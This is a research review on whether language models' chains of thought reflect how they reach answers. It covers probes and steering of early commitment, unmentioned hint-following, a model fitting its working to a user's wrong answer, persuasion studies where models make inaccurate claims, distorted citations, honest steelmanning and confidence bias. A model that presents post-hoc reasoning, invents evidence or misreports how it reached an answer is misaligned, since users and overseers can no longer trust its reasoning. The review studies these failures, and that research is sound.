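In most of the pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged, the stated facts changed between responses. A model would give different release dates for the same film, and each date supported the same answer. A model might also contradict itself without any prior preference, because it recalls the facts differently each time, dating a film to 1994 in one run and 1996 in another.

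Chance explains little of this. A model guessing at random would give the same answer at least 15 times out of 20 on about 4% of pairs, and half of those would go against its general lean. But when the researchers collected far more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

An effect of the wording is harder to rule out. The question "Was X released later than Y?" might lead the model to recall too late a date for X, and the model would then base its answer on that date instead of choosing the answer first. Against this, Arcuschin and colleagues point to pairs like the river and the salt flat, in which the model recalled the same facts both times and changed only its argument. These made up 18% of the flagged pairs in the median model, and different recall cannot explain them. In another 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers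 think it suspicious that the model gave the correct value in one question and a wrong value in the other, but an effect of wording would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that they have not established what causes what.

Their second experiment is closer to the separate rejection part of the test, and it involves correct answers. A problem from the Putnam mathematics competition asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model had tried only that one set of numbers for n above 1. In a new session, the same model judged the step an obviously invalid deduction.

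### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it reasons, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the answer. Two studies from March 2026 looked for this trace with probes, the simple classifiers that Yang and Jia had used to predict retractions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon.

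Their probe needs only two averages. They took the mean activation μ_yes over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and the mean μ_no over those it went on to answer "no", and subtracted one from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

For a new question, the score is the cosine similarity between the activation and w, which is high when the two point in the same direction. Cox and colleagues report the accuracy of these scores as an AUC, the probability that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table gives the average AUC over the five models.

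| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On the logic problems, the models apparently worked out much of the answer as they wrote. The sports questions don't fit neatly into either group, because the probe predicted the answers well and reasoning still improved accuracy.

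### Pushing the internal answer the other way

A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether the direction w has any influence, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations x while the model was writing:

x̃ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". The researchers applied this push to questions the model had answered correctly, always toward the wrong answer. The push often changed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

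The models' reasoning before a wrong answer corresponds to the two factors in Wan and colleagues' equation. Sometimes the premises changed. For example, when asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, one model normally gave a true premise and the right answer, but when pushed toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite conclusion. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the model's answer did not follow from them. Many other outputs were incoherent, with false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those, and these became more common as the push grew stronger.

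The Messi case is good evidence that the model was still reasoning competently, since it found a falsehood that would make the wrong answer sensible. The cases with true premises are weaker evidence of an early commitment, because Cox and colleagues applied the push at every word, including the final answer, and it may have influenced only the choice of that last word. They also tried the method on one reasoning model. The probe could predict its answers to some extent, but pushing rarely changed them.

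### Working backwards from a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at one false step in a calculation. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round the result down, adding that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

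The researchers then traced the internal features that had contributed to "0.8" back to the user's 4 and to the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. In effect, the model had fitted its reasoning to the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. However, the case does not clearly meet the condition of separate rejection, because a model that cannot calculate the cosine may have no basis for rejecting 0.8.

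Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, a coarser tool, to look for the same behaviour on thousands of the hinted multiple-choice questions described in the first section. They kept only runs whose reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82 whether it would switch to the hinted option, which is well above chance but far from perfect.

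They also compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete reasoning and judged whether the hint had decided the answer. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and those applied after it had finished did better. A stronger model in place of GPT-5 nano might narrow that gap.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. On one set of questions, with a hint attributed to an expert, its accuracy for Qwen3-8B was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But in the Qwen and Gemma models, the hinted option was also easy to recover at the end of runs in which the model had rejected it.

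### Confidence that does not build

Interrupting a model is another way to find out when it settles on an answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought at eleven evenly spaced points from start to end. At each point, they had the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often those answers matched its final one. If 95% of the answers already match before any reasoning, the reasoning does little to determine the final answer.

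They call a chain prematurely confident if these percentages do not rise fairly steadily, meaning that the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and position is below 0.4. The correlation depends only on the order of the percentages, not the size of the changes, so a steady rise from 90% to 100% counts as gradual even though the answer was nearly fixed from the start.

Gai and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions and used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the reasoning for logical flaws. Prematurely confident chains contained more flaws on all four sets, but the difference was large only on CommonsenseQA, where they averaged 0.47 flaws per answer compared with 0.17 for the others. The averages on law-school admission questions were 5.84 and 4.36, and the difference on the other two sets was about 10%. The difference on CommonsenseQA also appeared among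 correct answers. With a slightly higher cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident correct answers had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other correct answers.

These counts depend on o3-mini's judgement, and one of the published examples looks like a mistake. The question was which idea a man named James might not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour "control model" and chose "manual". Gai and colleagues present this answer as contradicting the model's reasoning, but if James would favour "control model", it is the wrong answer to a question about what he would dislike.

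On the car-wash question, a model can keep a fixed answer even when its reasoning comes close to the decisive fact, which is that the car has to be at the car wash. In one run reported in *Committed Before Reasoning*, the model's reasoning covered walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash but did not follow this up, and the model recommended walking.

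The study also used an activation oracle, a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before the model named its choice, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 clear readings from unrelated prompts. The 15 include five of the six runs that ended with the correct answer, so longer reasoning may sometimes overturn an early leaning. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and one question, and the oracle's answers depend on how its question is worded. In runs where the model had just begun to recommend walking, the oracle detected this 11 times out of 16 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but only twice when asked what answer the model would give.

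### Misstating facts the model can recall

A model can also get a fact wrong in a long chain of thought but right when asked about it separately. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on 2,500 problems. For each wrong answer, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, located the faulty step. If the step contained a false fact, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question and gave it to the small model. In nearly 70% of the cases, the small model answered correctly once the surrounding reasoning was removed.

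For the version without long reasoning, this accounts for 22.76% of all answers and 68% of wrong ones. When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the 68% fell to 59%. They also appear to have asked each standalone question only once, which is a lenient test of whether a model knows something.

The errors resemble snowballed claims in that the model rejects them elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show that the model was defending a conclusion. Ordinary distraction could produce the same result. When the researchers added irrelevant conditions to school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, even though it had no earlier answer to defend.

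### Training models to commit later

Gai and colleagues used their measure of confidence to change how models reason. They began with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and the training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Rewarding only the final answer can strengthen premature confidence, so they adjusted each attempt's score according to when the right answer appeared. They cut the reasoning at six points, recorded the share c of immediate answers that were correct at each, and subtracted

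P = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆),

where η sets the strength of the adjustment.

With η = 1, an attempt whose accuracy rises evenly from 0 to 1 has P = −0.7 and so gets a bonus of 0.7. An attempt that is right from the start has P = 0, so it gets neither a bonus nor a penalty.

On hard versions of Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%. The share of answers with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the gain came from rewarding partial progress in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. When the researchers adjusted only the correct attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points.

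The training produced smaller gains in other tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025 at least once in 64 tries, up from 11. A 7-billion-parameter model given AIME problems with misleading hints mentioned the hint in only 22.2% of its answers, up from 15.2%.

Hu and colleagues rewarded individual steps instead. During training, the model compared each step with its other attempts at the same problem, and steps that those attempts supported earned more credit. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of answers that misstated known facts fell from 22.76% to 16.90%, but training took about 40% longer. Comparing attempts can catch an error about a fact the model usually gets right, but not an error it makes every time.

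Arcuschin and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, training models on pairs of reversed questions and penalizing them for giving the same answer to both.

### When the reasoning does real work

A model's early answer is often correct. The five models that Cox and colleagues tested correctly answered 79% to 90% of the questions about social behaviour without any reasoning. On questions like these, a model that makes a mistake partway through its reasoning may do better to keep its first answer than to switch to the one the mistake leads to.

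On harder problems, a model may not settle on an answer early. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of a system that can act or abstain, probed for the decision at several points in the reasoning. Three quarters of the way through, the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.68, barely above the 0.631 obtained from the text alone, but at the end it was 0.976. *Why2Speak* notes that a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written, but the low earlier figures suggest that the decision formed late. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the step at which a reasoning model's answer becomes final, so a single chain of thought can contain real work before that step and padding after it. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, the models ignored hints most often on algebra problems, where they could calculate the answer themselves.

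A model's reasoning may still affect its answer even when a probe can predict that answer in advance. A teacher who knows a pupil well can often predict the pupil's answer before the pupil has worked it out. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that only an intervention can show whether the displayed reasoning caused the answer.

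Cox and colleagues made two such interventions on answers that had been correct. They first replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the answers mostly did not depend on the written reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer. On the questions about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though the probe had predicted the answers to these questions almost perfectly.

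## Steelmanning: arguing for an assigned side

A steelman is the strongest honest case for a view. It is the opposite of a straw man, which is a weak version of an opponent's view, set up because it is easy to attack. People build steelmen to understand an opponent or to test their own opinion. A user who types "Give me the best case that Pluto is a planet" is asking a language model for a steelman.

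The user openly chooses the conclusion and asks for support that fits it, so the only part of the working test left to apply is whether the model rejects its own claims when asked about them separately and neutrally. If it does, the model has gone beyond what an honest steelman allows.

The risk comes from the word "strongest". Let s(c) be how much a claim c would help the assigned side if the reader believed it. An honest steelman is then the set of claims C, within whatever length the answer allows, that solves

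maximise Σ s(c) over all c in C, subject to every c in C being true.

No model solves this problem explicitly, but the formula separates the goal from the limit on it, and a typical prompt states only the goal. Without the limit, a false claim that would help a lot ranks above a true claim that helps a little. The limit weakens the argument least when most of the facts favour the assigned side, so a model should be most likely to make false claims when it has to defend a weak position.

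### What an honest steelman allows

A writer can strengthen a one-sided case in four ways:

- Selecting: stating true facts that help the side.
- Omitting: leaving out true facts that hurt it.
- Overstating: presenting a true fact as larger, more certain or more widely accepted than it is.
- Inventing: stating as fact something false, or something the writer has no grounds for.

The user asked for a selective case, but omissions are harder to judge because every one-sided case leaves something out. In court this does little harm, because the judge knows that each lawyer speaks for one side and hears from both. A chatbot's user may never hear the other side, so an honest steelman can omit contrary facts only if it is labeled as one side's case, which takes a single sentence at the start.

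Telling readers that a case is one-sided does not make up for exaggerated claims or invented evidence. They can look for the missing facts, but they cannot tell which of the stated facts are wrong. False support also defeats the purpose of steelmanning, because testing an opinion against it does not show how the opinion holds up against real evidence.

Debaters often exaggerate, and audiences expect it, so obvious rhetoric such as calling Pluto "everyone's favourite planet" is excusable. But a false statement about Pluto's mass is not, because readers will take it literally.

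### A constructed example: Pluto

No model wrote the claims in this example. Suppose that a user first asks for a neutral list of facts and gets this:

- Pluto orbits the Sun and is nearly round.
- Pluto is about 2,377 km wide. Eris, another body beyond Neptune, is about 2,326 km wide but roughly a quarter more massive.
- Pluto has five known moons, and Mercury has none.
- In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the region around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it does not qualify.
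- Some planetary scientists reject that definition.

The user then asks for the best case on each side. The table sorts eight claims that might appear.

| Claim | Side | Move | Comparison with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto is the widest known body beyond Neptune. | Planet | Selecting | True |
| Pluto has five moons, while Mercury has none. | Planet | Selecting | True, though the 2006 definition does not mention moons |
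| Pluto dwarfs everything else beyond Neptune. | Planet | Overstating | It is about 2% wider than Eris |
| Pluto is the most massive body beyond Neptune. | Planet | Inventing | Eris is more massive |
| Eris is more massive than Pluto, and astronomers do not count it as a planet. | Not a planet | Selecting | True |
| Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies. | Not a planet | Selecting | True |
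| All astronomers agree that Pluto is not a planet. | Not a planet | Overstating | Some planetary scientists disagree |
| Pluto is too small for its gravity to have made it round. | Not a planet | Inventing | It is nearly round |

The table doesn't include omission because omission is a property of a whole answer, not of any one claim. An answer that gave only the first two claims would contain nothing false, but it would leave out Eris's greater mass and the reason Pluto fails the 2006 definition. That answer would be an honest steelman if it were labeled as the case for one side, but it would be misleading if the user had just asked whether Pluto is a planet.

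Some wording falls between these categories. "Pluto is the largest known body beyond Neptune" is true by width but false by mass. "Largest" makes a stronger case than "widest" because it lets the reader assume both. Once the model has written "largest", "and most massive" is a natural continuation, even though it contradicts a fact the model gave a few lines earlier.

The working test catches invented claims more easily than overstatements, and it misses omissions. If the steelman claims that Pluto is more massive than Eris, a model that knows the answer will name Eris when asked in a fresh context which has more mass. To expose an overstatement, the user has to ask about degree, such as how much wider Pluto is than Eris. The user can find omissions only by comparing the steelman with the neutral list.

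### How accurate models are when they argue a side

The most extensive evidence comes from research on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave the model one of 707 positions to argue for and one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

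The researchers tested persuasion rather than steelmanning. They scored a model by how far it moved people's opinions, but people can change their opinions for bad reasons, and a steelman can be excellent even if it changes nobody's mind.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so the two mostly agreed on which claims were more accurate. But GPT-4o could still have been somewhat too strict or too lenient throughout, because correlation doesn't measure that.

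The most persuasive strategy was to present a lot of facts and evidence. The models that persuaded best were least accurate when they used this strategy.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The comparisons within each row are more reliable than the absolute scores. With the same strategy, GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, which is a bigger difference than changing the strategy made in either experiment.

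The percentages also don't show how much more the models said. With the information strategy, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Going by the averages, at least nine of those claims were inaccurate, up from about two, and at least 15 were accurate, up from fewer than eight. Listeners had no way of telling the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

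Optimizing a model for persuasion had mixed effects on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods on open-weight Llama models. In the first, a separate model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 draft replies would be, and the system sent the highest-rated one. This moved opinions by a further 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The second method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. This made them 4.89 points more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had changed independently of the study. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

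Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims look more like a by-product of asking for so many claims. Once a model has used up the well-supported facts for its side, it can add more claims only by using weaker ones.

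These results are weaker evidence about the effect of taking sides than they might seem. Every strategy came with an assigned position, so comparing the strategies isolates the effect of demanding more facts. Measuring the effect of the side would require neutral conversations about the same issues. The researchers also did not ask the models separately whether the false claims were true. The model may have been able to reject some of them, like the false factorisations in the experiments on prime numbers, and others may have been honest mistakes.

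### Newer models against expert humans

People who argue an assigned side also get things wrong, so judging the models fairly requires a human baseline. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. In the experiments on attitudes, each persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the models again had instructions to rely on information.

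The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Their accuracy "varied widely", with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Arguing a side with many facts therefore doesn't have to lead to a high rate of false claims, since some models argued this way and made a smaller share of errors than people did.

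A model can get a smaller share of its claims wrong than a debater does and still make more false claims, because it makes more claims overall. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The debaters made roughly three, an estimate based on the reported effect of later coaching, which added 1.6 claims, or 54%. A model that got 95% of its claims right would still make nearly two false ones in each conversation.

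Outsiders can check little of this. The researchers have released 24 example conversations but not the rest, because the unreleased conversations often contain personal data and the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not allow transcripts to be shared. Without the full set, nobody else can ask a model in a fresh context about the false claims it made.

### Changing a known fact to meet a requirement

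The pressure to stretch the facts is easiest to see when a request has few honest answers. For *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 for ten famous articles from peer-reviewed journals on each of 25 computer science topics. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so journal articles were scarce for many topics. The models could not search the web or add explanations, and they had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. They could express doubt only through a confidence score for each article.

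Niimi ran each model with extended reasoning and with little or none, which gave 250 references per condition. Twenty students searched for each one on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked the results. A model could make three kinds of error. It could break the rule by citing a real conference paper or preprint, correctly labeled, misrepresent such a paper as a journal article, or invent an article.

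| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distorted a real paper | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented an article | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these (calculated) | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, one of the published tables has 8.8% for invented articles, but the count of 20 in 250 gives 8.0%.)

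One distorted reference was for Autoformer, a method for forecasting time series. The model gave the right authors, title and year, but it placed the NeurIPS conference paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and added a false volume, issue and page range. These false details were the part of the reference that the request required. A reader who checked only whether the paper exists would miss the error.

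Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. The last row of the table, which assumes that the three kinds of error do not overlap, suggests a more favourable reading. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's rule-breaking by 61.6 points, while distortions and inventions together rose by 8.8. References with none of the three errors made up most of the difference, so the model had mainly become better at finding real journal articles. The increase in distortion is still worrying, because it happened in both models and these errors are the hardest to notice. However, the statistical tests treat all 250 references as independent, even though the models produced them in lists of ten.

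Niimi infers, but does not show, that the models knew the true venue. The inference rests on Autoformer's citation count, since models tend to memorize famous references. A direct test would be to ask the same model, in a fresh context and with no rule about journals, where Autoformer was published. Niimi recommends giving models an acceptable alternative, such as permission to answer "I don't know", but did not test whether this would help. For a model asked to steelman a position, the equivalent would be permission to say that the case is weak or that it has no more good arguments.

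### Arguing against the model's own view

A model may have its own view of a question before the user assigns it a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured those views first. They gave GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without a factual answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. Then they asked reworded versions and dropped any question on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

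The models then debated each other in three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In some debates a model chose its side, and in others the researchers assigned it one. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the model's belief. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but they rarely switched without a description.

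All four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the models' beliefs. The judge tended to pick the same side of a given question regardless of who was arguing, and did so in 84.5% of its decisions when the debaters wrote simultaneously. The debaters also shared some views, such as putting the law ahead of a promise when the two conflicted. If the judge held similar views, the side a model believed in would win more often even if the model argued both sides equally well.

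In a separate comparison, however, models did not write weaker arguments for positions they had rejected. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair were about the same question and came from the same model, one for its own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat usually found the argument against the model's own view clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

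That is only partly reassuring to someone reading a steelman. The study did not measure factual accuracy, and GPT-5-chat judged how well evidence supported an argument, not whether the evidence was real. In the persuasion experiments, asking for more evidence lowered the accuracy of the most persuasive models. These ratings therefore cannot show whether a seemingly well-supported argument for a side the model does not hold rests on real or invented evidence.

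### One model on both sides

A user can also have one model argue both sides in turn, a format sometimes called steelman solitaire. The model writes the best case for a position, then the best reply, then the best answer to that reply, and so on until it has nothing new to add. Each side supplies some of what the other omitted. In the Pluto example, the case against would probably mention that Eris is more massive, which would expose the invented claim in the opposing case.

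The format has two weaknesses. First, the model writes each reply with its earlier claims in context, so it may build on an invented fact instead of correcting it. Second, a user who reads only one exchange may be swayed by whichever side spoke last. When Carro and colleagues had debaters speak one after the other, the judge favoured the second speaker by more than chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Running the exercise twice, in separate sessions and with a different side going first each time, would address the order effect and make invented facts easier to spot, because an invented fact is less likely to appear in both sessions.

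### When obedience is a good explanation

A model that argues for a false claim because someone told it to may simply be following instructions, not reasoning badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-4.5 discuss science, logic and probability questions with students and argue for assigned answers, which were often wrong. The prompt explicitly allowed false information and explained that the participants had agreed to some temporary deception. The researchers report that the model could answer the questions correctly when prompted to. As with the flat-earth speech, the instruction fully explains the model's false arguments.

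But the explanation accounts only for the model's behaviour and does not protect the listener. The students knew that their adviser might sometimes be wrong, but not that it had been assigned an answer. In the last of five conversations, the model always argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Students whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations recognized that it made many false statements, but not why. As explanations, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction at 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

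Obedience is a poor explanation for a model's false claims when the instruction did not ask for falsehoods. The information strategy in the 2025 persuasion experiments called for high-quality facts, yet 44% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate. Llama 3.1 405B made only slightly more inaccurate claims when the researchers told it to fabricate than when they told it to use information, so most of its errors did not depend on having permission to fabricate. This counts against the idea that GPT-4.5 was obeying the broader instruction to persuade. Obedience explains false claims in a steelman even less well, since a request for a steelman asks for an honest case.

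Being asked to argue for one side also doesn't justify presenting that side's claims as settled fact. A user who asks for the best case that Pluto is a planet has agreed to hear one side. But the user may copy a false claim from the answer into a report, such as "Pluto is the most massive body beyond Neptune", and a colleague who reads it there won't know that it came from a one-sided case. The model can't control what the user copies, but it can label the case as one-sided and leave out false statements.

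An instruction to take a side most clearly fails to explain a claim when the model keeps making it after the assignment ends. Suppose that a model has argued for Pluto, and the user then writes, "Leave the argument aside. Which is more massive, Pluto or Eris?" If the model wrongly names Pluto, it is no longer following the instruction. To test whether the steelman caused the error, one could ask the same question after a case for Pluto, after a case against it, and in a fresh context. If the model names Pluto only after arguing for it, the most likely cause is its own earlier text, which might also shift the opinions it expresses later.

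## How taking a position raises stated confidence

A model that has given an answer tends to keep it, and its confidence in that answer often rises even when nothing new has entered the context. The size of the effect depends on what one means by confidence, which can be any of three things:

- Answer probability: the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. A model might put 80% on "b" and 20% on "a".
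- Stated confidence: the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Tone: how assertive the prose is, for example whether it says "clearly" or "probably".

A reader who sees only the answer "b" cannot tell whether its probability was 51% or 99%. A model's stated probability can also disagree with its written analysis. Schwarz (2026), writing for the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes cases in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right answer in its analysis and then stated a probability that did not match it.

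### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets six right, and 60% on the other ten and also gets six right. Its confidence is 30 points too high on the first ten and exactly right on the rest. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the N answers:

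ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 points.

A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence does not help anyone spot its errors. If the same model stated 60% confidence on all 20 questions, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be no higher on the 12 right answers than on the eight wrong ones. Researchers use a separate metric, AUC, to measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

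Models often state high confidence whether or not they have taken a position. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models mostly stated confidence above 90% on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy varied widely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Measuring the effect of commitment therefore requires comparing the same model's confidence on the same question with and without its earlier answer.

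### An answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made that comparison, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each trial had four steps:

1. The model chose between two options, for example whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers recorded the probability of each option.
2. In the next prompt, the model's first answer either stayed visible or appeared only as "xx".
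3. The same prompt described a second model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx". It did not exist, so the researchers could give it any answer and any accuracy.
4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded the probabilities again.

They put 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations. The hidden condition would be impossible with people, who remember what they have just said.

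The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. All the changes to visible answers came from these trials. Without any advice, the model changed roughly one hidden answer in eight, going by the published averages.

It is reasonable for a model to keep its answer when it has no new information. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because the model's earlier answer contains no information about latitude that the model did not already have. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence an ideal reasoner would have, given the same starting point and advice. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

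| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Without advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden and 21 points too high when the answer was visible. The excess was smaller when the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it, because the ideal confidence in most of those trials was already close to 100%, which left little room to exceed it.

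Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had earlier looked for the same bias in models that evaluate options. The model in the latitude experiment wrote only "a" or "b", with no reasons, so confidence can rise without any argument to support the answer. This also means the experiment cannot show whether a model adjusts its reasons to fit its choice.

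### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but 8.8% of its own, so it was still processing the question. To test whether models rely more on the context than on their memory, they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as strong as before.

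The model's increased commitment to a visible earlier answer disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So an earlier answer raised the model's commitment only when the context presented it as the model's own.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can rise when the answer appears in its own reply, even if the model did not choose it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them correct. They placed each option in turn in the model's reply or in the user's message, then asked six open-weight models how likely that option was to be correct.

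Average confidence was higher on all three measures when the option was in the model's reply. The difference was 15.8 points for the probability of answering "true", 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. The stated percentage rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

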